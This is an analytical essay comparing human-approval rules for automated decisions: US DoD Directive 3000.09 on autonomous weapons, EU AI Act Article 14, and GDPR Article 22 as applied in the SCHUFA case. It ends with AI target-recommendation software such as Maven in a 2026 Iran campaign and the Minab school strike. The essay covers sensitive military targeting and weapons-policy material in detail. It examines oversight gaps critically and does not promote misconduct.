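| Training and interface | No separate item | Operators and commanders use adequate training, and the interface is clear |
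| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the first stage, the officials judge a design and a plan. Scharre welcomes the new reference to how the military expects to use the weapon, because a weapon can be safe in one use and dangerous in another. A missile that attacks any large ship it finds might allow enough human judgment in a naval battle far from trade routes, but in a busy strait the commander would have to know much more before launching it.

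The second stage requires a demonstration, which is harder to satisfy with paperwork. But the directive does not define a successful demonstration, so the officials could insist on watching crews deal with false targets under time pressure or accept a description of the interface and a training syllabus.

Both approvals apply to a type of weapon and cover every later use within their scope. The officials who grant them will not be present when an operator switches the weapon on. They can check that the weapon allows human judgment, but whether anyone exercises it depends on commanders and crews.

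A working group supports the three officials, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff. It can also tell a military service, on request, whether a weapon needs senior review. Under the 2012 edition, according to Scharre, it was unclear whom to ask, and nothing in the buying process required anyone to ask. The 2023 edition therefore says the department's buying rules must require programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review.

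### The four exemptions

Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed platform, such as a ship, against time-critical or saturation attacks. (A saturation attack sends so many weapons at once that the defenders cannot deal with each in turn.) They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment as opposed to people.
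3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel targets.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

The exemptions remove only the senior review. The general standard and the duties on testing, interfaces, training and law still apply to an exempt weapon, but the weapon avoids the requirement that its design account for risks to non-targets, which appears only in the list for senior review.

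Exempt systems limited to "materiel" targets can still endanger people. Scharre counts aircraft and vehicles as materiel, and both may have people inside. An exempt system barred from targeting a soldier may still shoot down the aircraft he is flying.

Under the directive's flowchart, the first exemption depends on whether a weapon is "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously. A weapon that could technically choose its own targets might therefore avoid review if the military plans to have an operator choose them. However, the directive forbids combatant commanders to use a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. This matters because changing a setting may be enough to make the weapon autonomous.

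The 2023 edition widened the exemptions for defensive weapons. Previously, the weapon had to be on the crewed ship or base it defended. Scharre explains that this gave people physical control, since they could walk over and shut the weapon down if it malfunctioned. Now the weapon may be elsewhere on the network. The 2023 edition also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which Scharre notes does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. That omission is hard to justify, because the case for letting a machine fire without individual approval is strongest when a crew will die unless it reacts within seconds, and the new exemption sets a looser condition where there is no crew to save.

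The 2012 edition said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not start selecting targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 edition leaves out this sentence. The new definitions may cover most of the same cases, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so would normally need senior review. But the old sentence explicitly excluded such a design from the semi-autonomous category, and engineers may find it easier to follow than a chain of definitions.

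### Modified weapons and the waiver

A weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the original review and take it outside what the officials approved. Adding autonomous functions to an older weapon also triggers the review, unless an exemption applies. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, emphasises that this applies even if the weapon has been in service for years.

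For AI weapons, this rule could require frequent reviews or almost none. The directive requires that engineers be able to reprogram such weapons quickly, and during a war they might do so every week as the enemy changes its camouflage. One update might teach a drone to recognise a repainted version of the same vehicle, and another might add a new class of vehicle. Adding a class looks like a change of target set, so that update ought to return to the three officials. The update for repainted vehicles probably does not need to, although retraining can also unintentionally change how the drone classifies other objects. The directive has no numerical test for a substantial difference, so someone in the programme has to notice that an update might qualify and raise the question.

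Scharre calls the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the review in urgent cases an "escape clause" from the approval process. The list of officials who can request a waiver was joined by "and" in the 2012 edition but by "or" in the 2023 edition. He concludes that, in theory, one official can now request a waiver without the others agreeing. The directive does not define urgent need or set a time limit on the waiver.

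Under the 2012 directive, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, and the list of requirements it lets the Deputy Secretary waive includes legal review. A separate paragraph, outside that list, still requires the military services to have their lawyers review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon. The better reading is therefore that a waiver removes the senior officials' check on the legal review but leaves the review itself in place, though this is less certain than it was under the 2012 wording.

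### Flexible or empty?

Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, defends the standard in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He stresses that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a human in the loop, a phrase the drafters deliberately left out. In his view, the phrase falsely implies that someone supervises a weapon continuously, which is not true even of many conventional weapons. Nobody steers an unguided shell after the gun has fired. As he explains it, the directive requires a person to make an informed decision before the use of force and to be accountable for it.

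Horowitz's best argument is that any fixed level of human involvement would be wrong for some weapons. The strict rule needed for an autonomous tank in a town would make a ship's missile defences useless, and relaxing it to suit the ship would be reckless in the town. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to accept where the battlefield is "cleaner". He finds it easier to imagine showing that a weapon can recognise enemy ships or aircraft than that it can determine whether a particular person is a combatant.

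Scharre's notes on the text lend some support to this defence, although they mostly explain what changed and do not argue for a particular reading. Scharre highlights the directive's more specific requirements, such as the limits on time and area, the check on risks to non-targets and the new review of modified weapons. On this view, most of the constraint comes from these surrounding duties rather than from the word "appropriate".

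Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic find the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," unclear. Human Rights Watch adds that the directive does not specify who decides what level is appropriate. This is only partly right for weapons under senior review, because the three officials must verify that the design allows appropriate judgment. But they also work for the department that wants the weapon, and they have no outside definition to apply.

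The two groups prefer the word "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. They criticize the 2023 edition for deleting several references to "loss of control". The official who briefed civil society groups said that one of the deletions was made for technical accuracy and that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. The two groups want a treaty and matching national rules to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and all autonomous weapons that target people.

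If "meaningful" replaced "appropriate", engineers would still not know what to build, because the new word is hardly more precise. The United States had already complained in Geneva that countries interpret human control differently. The proposed ban on targeting people is much clearer, because one can usually tell whether a weapon was designed to attack people or equipment. The directive has no such ban, so a weapon that selects people as targets can go into service after senior review, or without review if the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver.

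To test whether the standard constrains anything, one can look for a weapon that would fail it. Horowitz gives the example of a weapon that could not be used in compliance with the law of war. But that weapon would also fail the legal review, so the sentence about judgment would add nothing in that case. He describes the senior review as a simple checklist based on existing rules, and sees that as a reason for the services not to fear it. A critic can use the same description to argue that the review adds very little.

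The department's paper for Geneva suggests a better example: an interface that presents targets so quickly that operators can only press "approve" by reflex. Such an interface allows little judgment, so the three officials should reject it even if every target is lawful. The standard therefore requires something beyond lawful targets. It would constrain designers much more if the department published a test for whether an interface allows enough judgment, such as a minimum time per decision or a share of false targets that crews have to catch.

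Vagueness has also made the directive seem stricter than it is. Kahn recounts that Human Rights Watch once described the 2012 edition as a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, and that some department leaders treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems. Yet by 2019, according to a department spokesperson cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon had been required to go through the review. So for at least its first six years, the directive may have discouraged some projects because people misunderstood it.

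### A mass missile attack

Suppose ten missiles approach a warship at 300 metres a second, and its radar detects them 15 kilometres away. They will arrive in 50 seconds. If one operator had to approve every shot, he would have five seconds for each missile, less than the 18 seconds the recruiter had for each application. He would almost certainly approve every shot, and the delay might allow a missile to sink the ship.

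Since 1980, the US Navy has had a weapon for this situation called Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships at close range. It recently defended Navy ships in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. Horowitz explains that a person normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that engages them by itself. He finds human judgment in both the command decision to authorise the system for the ship's defence and the operator's decision to switch modes.

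This is a good answer because the operator has to judge whether the ship is under mass attack, which he can do in the time available. Ten separate approvals would give him more formal control but less time to think. The weapon also fits the second exemption, since an operator supervises it and it defends a crewed ship against equipment. Human Rights Watch concedes that an exemption for such attacks "may be legitimate".

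Now suppose a friendly helicopter is returning to the ship during the attack. The operator was right that the ship is under attack, but not everything approaching is necessarily hostile. He could in principle stop the gun if he noticed the helicopter among ten missiles within a few seconds. Realistically, the protection has to come earlier, from testing whether the system can tell the two apart, training crews to check for friendly aircraft before they switch modes, and limiting the area in which the gun may fire. The directive requires work on all three. But because the weapon is exempt, no senior official has to verify that its design accounts for risks to non-targets.

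The time limit causes a similar problem. If the crew leaves the automatic mode on after the attack because another may follow, the original decision covers less and less of what the gun might do. The second exemption refers to intercepting "attempted" attacks, which suggests that it does not cover indefinite automatic operation in ordinary traffic. A clear rule might require the operator to renew the decision every few minutes. The directive leaves this to commanders' intentions and each weapon's procedures, so crews on two ships could operate the same type of gun differently and both comply.

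The argument from speed is also weaker for weapons used to attack. Horowitz imagines a future uncrewed aircraft with authority to find and shoot down enemy bombers in an active war zone. A commander authorises the mission, and the aircraft chooses which bombers to attack. This aircraft would need senior review because there is no saturation attack and no crewed ship to defend. Horowitz holds that the commander's authorisation supplies the human judgment and that the commander is accountable for the result.

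But commanders authorise the use of almost every military weapon. If authorisation alone were enough, nearly any weapon would meet the standard, and the critics would be right that it constrains nothing. This aircraft could be acceptable if the commander knows enough when authorising its use: that the area contains no airliners, how often the aircraft has mistaken an airliner for a bomber in tests, and that it will stop when the mission ends. The directive requires testing, training and limits that could provide this knowledge. The department decides, weapon by weapon, how much of it makes a judgment "appropriate".

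## Who must approve a decision, and at what moment

Officials who approve a type of weapon may do so years before anyone fires it. They can study test results and ask for more, but they know nothing about the particular aircraft or person it will hit. An operator who approves a single target knows where it is and perhaps what is next to it, but usually has little time and no way to check how engineers tested the software. Type approval (sign-off on a kind of system) and case approval (sign-off on one decision) therefore tend to catch different mistakes.

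Because both rules rely mainly on checks made in advance, neither generally requires a person to approve each decision. Under Article 14, a person only has to be able to reject an output. The retailer's software therefore does not breach Article 14 merely by sending an applicant a rejection before the recruiter has reviewed it. The directive likewise lets an approved autonomous weapon attack without a separate approval for each target.

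The EU has an exception for some biometric matches, and the US has one for nuclear weapons, which comes from outside the directive. Horowitz points out that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate committee's draft defence act would prohibit using AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

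### Two people for one face match

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. This includes using a camera to find wanted people in an airport hall. It excludes a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport, because the Act treats confirming a claimed identity separately.

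Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is much firmer than the rest of Article 14, because the oversight measures must "ensure" that nobody acts on an unconfirmed match, whereas paragraph 4 requires only that overseers be "enabled" to do certain things. A provider could comply by building a system that alerts officers in the hall only after two people have each logged in and confirmed the match.

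Article 14(5) requires the officers to confirm a match separately, which can make the second check much more effective. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the rate stays at one in five. Even officers who never speak to each other may make the same mistake, since they are probably looking at the same blurred picture. The article does not specify what they must see or how long they must spend checking.

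The second check also increases the number of true matches that officers wrongly reject. If each officer independently rejects one true match in ten, the pair will reject 19 in every 100. Nobody has to review the faces that the system failed to match, so the second check does not catch wanted people whom the system misses.

The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the uses in which a false match can do the most harm, because it may lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The exemption has to come from a law, so a police force cannot exempt itself, but Article 14(5) contains no criteria for what is disproportionate. The exemption does not cover deployers such as stadium operators, although they have less power over the people they identify.

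An exempt border agency must still comply with the rest of the Act, but Article 14 does not require anyone to confirm a match before the agency's officers act on it.

### Credit scores and Article 22 of the GDPR

Data protection law puts more pressure on organisations to involve a person in each decision. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

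There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A lender can therefore comply in two ways. It can have an employee genuinely decide each application, which is case approval, or it can automate the decisions under one of the exceptions and have an employee review only those that applicants object to.

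The leading case on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also maintained that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and the German court hearing her appeal referred the question to the CJEU.

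The Court read the word "decision" broadly and ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The effect on applicants was significant because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court also worried that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it does not have the information.

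This is equally awkward for a bank that relies on a loan officer's signature and for the retailer whose recruiters always follow the ranking. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, emphasises that the Court treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. If a lender's officers regularly approved people with low scores, for reasons they could explain, the same score might be only one piece of evidence.

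The Court did not say how often a lender may follow a score before the score becomes the decision, or what a reviewer has to do for her involvement to be more than nominal. Under joint guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. For the loan officer, that would mean looking at the applicant's income and the reason for a missed payment as well as the score.

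How often she agrees with the score is weaker evidence than it looks, since a careful officer would also agree with a very good score most of the time. The ruling also may not fully apply to a bank that calculates its own scores. The Court's argument about the gap in protection concerned three parties, and a bank that both scores and decides cannot claim that someone else has the explanation. The dispute would then be mainly about whether the bank's staff really decide anything.

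Article 22 may also change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, separate from those that postponed Article 14. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the changes would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the European Union's *Explanatory Note* (2026), from April, describes a compromise that would keep the prohibition but clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders could then more easily automate fully and offer review on request, and would have less reason to involve an officer in every decision. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) places the proposal before the member states' permanent representatives on 1 June.

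### Why a formation of tanks counts and a model of tank does not

Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon approves each case by selecting a target or "specific target group." The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of tanks as such a group, but not a model of tank.

The directive does not explain the distinction, but the reason is probably what the operator can know. If a reconnaissance aircraft finds eight tanks on a road, the set of targets is fixed before launch, and the operator can ask whether they are hostile and who else is on the road. If the target is "any tank of this model", the weapon has to identify the tanks that match, and the operator may never have seen them. One might belong to an allied army that bought the same model, and another might be abandoned beside a school.

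The number of targets does not determine whether they are a specific group. An operator who selects a formation of forty tanks approves a specific group of targets. If he selects only a tank model, he approves a rule for finding targets, even if the valley contains just one tank of that model. Approving such a rule is closer to type approval, even though he does it during a mission.

Tan imagines a brigade launching a drone swarm at a tank formation that its reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan writes that it is uncertain whether the swarm may then search for the individual tanks, even within the area it was sent to. Doing so would arguably break the link to the original human judgment.

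Whether the operator's selection still covers the tanks should probably depend on how the drones find them. If each tank has been tracked continuously since the operator selected the formation, the selection can still apply. If the drones search the area again for anything similar, they are choosing targets from a description, and it is hard to see how the weapon is still semi-autonomous. The directive contains no rule on how long a selection stays valid.

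The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, copies the definition of a specific target group and so would leave Tan's puzzle largely unresolved. However, if communications were lost, it would bar weapons on unmanned platforms from attacking targets no operator had selected. That would restore much of the sentence the department dropped from its directive in 2023.

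Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator to select an autonomous weapon's target, but practice can be stricter. Tan describes the American defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

### Four decisions side by side

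In the table below, the border agency's camera searches for people on a watch list, and the lender buys its scores from an outside agency. The missile homes in on one aircraft that a pilot has chosen. The drone searches an area for a type of enemy vehicle and attacks what it finds. The drone is hypothetical as an American weapon, since Tan knows of no report that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

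| Case | Who signs | What they sign | When | What they can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Border face match | Two trained officers, unless a law exempts the agency | That this traveller is the person on the list | After the match, before anyone acts on it | The two images, and perhaps the traveller |
| Credit refusal | A loan officer, if the lender uses one | The refusal of this application | Before the refusal, or afterwards if the applicant objects | The application and the score, but often not the reasons for the score |
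| Guided missile | The pilot | An attack on this aircraft | Just before launch | Sensor data on the aircraft and its surroundings |
| Autonomous drone | Three senior officials at each stage of review, then a commander | The type of drone, then its use in one area for a limited time | Often years ahead, then shortly before the mission | Test results, then intelligence about the area, but not the vehicle it will hit |

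The cases differ in when people approve a decision as much as in who must approve it. At the border, officers judge a match after the system produces it, so they have a chance to notice a mistake. The pilot decides before the missile acts, so his decision can prevent an attack on the wrong aircraft, but it can't correct a seeker that locks onto a different one on the way. With the drone, people give all the approvals before it selects a target.

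Horowitz plays down this difference. He imagines a future missile for use where communications fail. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker and searches for a target with image-recognition software. Nobody can override it after launch. Horowitz argues that it differs from existing radar-guided missiles in having a smarter seeker.

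That is right about who is accountable, but a pilot who launches a missile to find an aircraft may know much less than one who has chosen a specific aircraft. The first pilot may have identified only a stretch of sky where the enemy probably is, which matters if an airliner might also cross it.

The legal pressure to involve a person in each decision is strongest in some of the cases where a mistake is easiest to repair. OQ could contest a refusal and might get her loan a month later, whereas nobody can reverse a missile strike. The military has a reason to leave a person out of individual decisions that a bank lacks, because an enemy may jam its communications or attack faster than anyone can approve a response. But that reason is much weaker when a drone has a working radio link and is searching for parked vehicles without time pressure.

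### Catching errors

If a lender's approver accepts every output of its software, the decisions are only as accurate as those the software alone would make, but they take longer and the lender has to pay the approver's salary.

If the software is more accurate than the person, an approver who intervenes may make things worse. Suppose a score leads to the right decision for 950 of 1,000 applicants and the wrong one for 50. A loan officer corrects 20 of the 50 wrong decisions but also overturns 38 of the 950 right ones. Although she has caught 40% of the errors and left 96% of the right decisions alone, the number of wrong decisions has risen from 50 to 68.

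More generally, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of correct outputs that she makes wrong. Her review reduces the number of errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *s* × (1 − *e*). The more accurate the software is, the larger *c* must be relative to *s*. She must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to make a correct one wrong when the software is wrong 5% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely when it is wrong 1% of the time.

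This sum treats all errors as equal, but they rarely are. A border officer who rejects a true match may let a wanted person through, while one who confirms a false match may have an innocent traveller detained. A government could reasonably accept several errors of the first kind to avoid one of the second. Average accuracy also hides the cases in which the reviewer has information that the machine lacks, such as news that a ceasefire began an hour ago. She can then be right where the machine is wrong, even if it is more accurate overall. This is a reason to give her the unusual cases and the time to study them, rather than a thousand routine ones.

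Giving approvers separate sources of information matters more than adding approvers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos was an experienced and attentive human in the loop, but all his information supported the same conclusion. Another officer with the same information would quite likely have approved too.

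Ramos concludes that software should inform such decisions but never make them. He thinks a system that compared the sensor reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. But he argues that AI cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat, where a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He is less worried about autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean.

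His story shows how a machine might help a person who is about to make a mistake, but it is poor evidence that people judge better than machines, because the person in it judged wrongly. His argument that more data and computing power will not close the gap is a prediction that only tests in comparable conditions could settle.

### Fixing responsibility

Ramos recalls immediately telling his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He had missed the error when he gave his approval, but the approval made it clear who had weighed the facts and could have refused.

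A record of who approved a decision is less useful when that person approves everything. If a loan officer has a few seconds for each case and cannot see the reasons for a score, blaming her mainly protects the people who bought the software and set her workload. The SCHUFA case raised a similar problem. SCHUFA said the lender made the decision, although the lender would generally have been unable to explain the score. The Court shifted part of the legal responsibility to SCHUFA, which had produced the score.

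A person can be responsible for decisions without approving each one. In Horowitz's account, a commander who authorises autonomous aircraft for a mission is responsible for what the aircraft do. The Schiff bill would put a similar idea into law by requiring the Defense Secretary to ensure that a "designated commander" is accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed to choosing the target. The bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Because accountability can cover a "class" of engagements, one officer could be accountable for hundreds of attacks without having looked at any of the targets.

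Holding a senior commander responsible may be fairer than blaming the operator, because he can demand more tests, shrink the search area or refuse to use the weapon, and an operator often can't. But the further the responsible person is from the attack, the harder it is to say what he did wrong. His approval establishes responsibility well only if it is clear what he approved. In Tan's example, if the drones hunt down the scattered tanks in a way that violates the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target is responsible, because that target was lawful and the drones arguably attacked something else.

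### Respecting the person affected

Some people would object to a machine's decision even if it were always correct. They hold that a person who is to be killed, or denied something important, is owed a decision-maker who understands what is at stake for her and could decide otherwise. On this view, a machine can classify a man as a target but cannot grasp that it is ending a life, so it treats him as an object. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar argument in 2013. He wanted a human being to make the decision to use lethal force and to bear the moral weight of each death.

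Ramos similarly writes that computers "mechanistically dehumanize targets", because they compare patterns of pixels and do not see a child or a broom. Human Rights Watch wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called weapons that could attack human beings by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable".

A milder form of the argument applies to credit. As the CJEU describes it, SCHUFA scores people on the assumption that they will behave like others with comparable characteristics. An applicant may want to object that she is not those other people, and the right to give her point of view lets her say so to someone who can act on it. The Court, however, explained the purpose of Article 22 in terms of risks to people's rights and interests, such as discrimination, rather than dignity.

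Critics reply that the dignity argument makes killing by humans seem more respectful than it is. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates and never see the people they hit, and soldiers at close range sometimes kill out of panic or hatred. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons pose no unique threat to their victims' dignity. Critics also ask what respect requires if a machine would kill fewer civilians by mistake, since the extra people killed because an army insisted on human judgment would gain little from someone having thought about them first.

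Supporters can answer that cruelty by soldiers also violates dignity, so it does not excuse another violation. The artillery comparison is harder for them to answer. If a commander only has to consider the people in an area generally, then he can also meet the requirement when he sends an autonomous weapon there. But much ordinary bombardment fails the test if he must consider each person individually. Supporters could accept that result or limit their claim to machines that pick out individual people. The narrower claim is easier to defend and fits the proposed ban on weapons that target people, but it does not cover most weapons aimed at ships, aircraft and radars.

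Whichever side is right, an approver who always follows the machine does not protect the dignity of the person affected. A loan officer who signs a refusal without reading the file only appears to consider the applicant's case. An honest automated letter might be more respectful, since she would at least learn from it that nobody had looked at her file yet and that she could ask someone to. An officer who reads the file, listens to her explanation and then agrees with the score has considered her case, even though the loan is still refused.

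If the score alone is more accurate, that attention may lead to more wrong decisions, as in the example above, where it added 18 per 1,000 applicants. A lender can avoid many of these errors by letting the software decide first and giving a proper hearing to anyone who contests a refusal. An army cannot offer a hearing after a strike, so if the people it attacks are owed any individual consideration, someone has to give it before the weapon fires.

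## Systems that escape both rules

Before many American strikes, software now gathers intelligence on possible targets, proposes them to an officer and ranks them. This software is a decision-support system because it makes recommendations and leaves the action to a person. The AI Act excludes it when it is purely military, and the directive covers it only in part, if at all, because it does not fire weapons itself.

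### Where the directive stops

The directive's requirements apply to weapon systems. When a program at a headquarters proposes a building as a target and an officer approves it, the officer has selected the target, and a missile launched from elsewhere carries out the attack. The program neither selects nor engages the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the directive.

The boundary is less clear for semi-autonomous weapons. The directive's glossary says their functions can include finding potential targets and cueing them to an operator. If a drone's own computer marks a truck on the operator's screen, the duties on testing, interfaces and training cover that function. A program at headquarters could perform the same function by marking the truck and sending its position to the drone's crew, but the program is a separate product that few people would call a weapon. One could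 argue that the program and the drone together form one weapon system. In practice, as CSIS observes, people still interpret the category in terms of the "effector", the drone or missile that does the damage.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI controlling it. As long as AI only supports the chain, a person can stop a strike by refusing a bad recommendation, provided they can recognise that it is bad.

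Targeting software is still subject to other law. The law of war obliges attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the rules of engagement bind the officer who approves the target. The requirements missing from the directive are mostly about engineering. If the software is not part of a weapon system, the directive does not require the department to test it against deceptive data, certify that its users understand its limits or make its data sources auditable. The department may do these things under other policies.

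### One target, from sensor to strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a walled compound beside an enemy naval base, and a missile hits the compound years later. If the software is exclusively military, the AI Act applies to none of the steps in between. The table shows which steps the directive covers, on the most natural reading of its 2023 text.

| Step | What happens | Does the directive apply? |
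| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor data | A satellite photographs the compound | No |
| Database record | An analyst records it as part of the base | No |
| Ranked list | Software combines the record with other intelligence, ranks the compound 40th and suggests a missile | Probably not, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| Checks | Analysts and lawyers examine the proposal | Only indirectly, through the duty to follow the law of war |
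| Click | A commander approves the strike | Yes: whoever authorises the weapon must act "with appropriate care" |
| Flight and impact | The missile flies to the chosen point | Yes: the services must have tested the missile and trained its operators |
| Damage assessment | Analysts work out what the missile hit | No |

A cruise missile that flies to a point an officer has chosen most naturally counts as semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review but must meet the directive's other requirements. Those requirements are strictest for the final steps before a strike. If the analyst's record is wrong or out of date, the missile can work exactly as tested and still kill the wrong people. The directive covers the commander's click, but the commander's knowledge of the compound comes mostly from steps it does not cover.

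### Maven in the Iran war

The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated it in a company video in March. According to ABC 17 News, the software can identify potential military targets and move them into a "workflow" for leaders to consider. Stanley said the same work had previously taken eight or nine systems. Also in March, according to CSIS, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's plans and budget.

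Officials have openly confirmed that the United States used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons to attack them. In written testimony to a House committee in May, Stanley (2026) presented the war as proof of the approach, citing four times as many users as before and eight times the daily AI data consumption. He said the tools "amplify human judgment".

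Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That figure does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target and five teams about seven minutes, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before the war. The Defense Department has not published how many people were checking targets or what each of them saw, and both are needed to judge whether approval was more than a formality.

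The role of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, is less certain. The Independent's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* states that Maven uses Claude, and quotes a source who says the model helps staff get through intelligence reports faster and does not decide what to strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both could be true, since Claude could suggest targets without deciding which to strike. But the figure of 1,000 is suspiciously close to the number of targets hit, and somebody may have confused the two.

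Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in a statement broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools can reduce work that took hours or even days to seconds. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not ensure control when AI plays a larger role in finding and recommending targets and leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern extended beyond weapons that select and engage targets themselves, which the directive treats most strictly.

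### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. By all accounts most of the dead were children, but the death toll is disputed. A letter from lawmakers to Defense Secretary Hegseth cites reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children (U.S. Senate, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

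The United States was almost certainly responsible for the strike on the school. On 11 March The New York Times (2026), citing American officials and others familiar with the preliminary findings, reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible for the Tomahawk missile strike. President Trump had suggested that Iran could be to blame. More than 120 days after the strike, AP (2026) found that the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor released the findings.

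The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. CNN's sources said the military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems did not communicate.

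A Bloomberg investigation in September gave more detail, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation in a partisan newsletter, under a headline that goes further than the findings it relays. According to this summary, walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the military compound by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The investigators listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with old data and staff cuts.

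Nobody has shown publicly that Maven put the school on the target list, or that the officer who approved the strike relied on a Maven recommendation. Former military officials and others told Semafor that people were to blame (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Military Times summarises their explanation as stale, human-curated data that staff had fed into Maven. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

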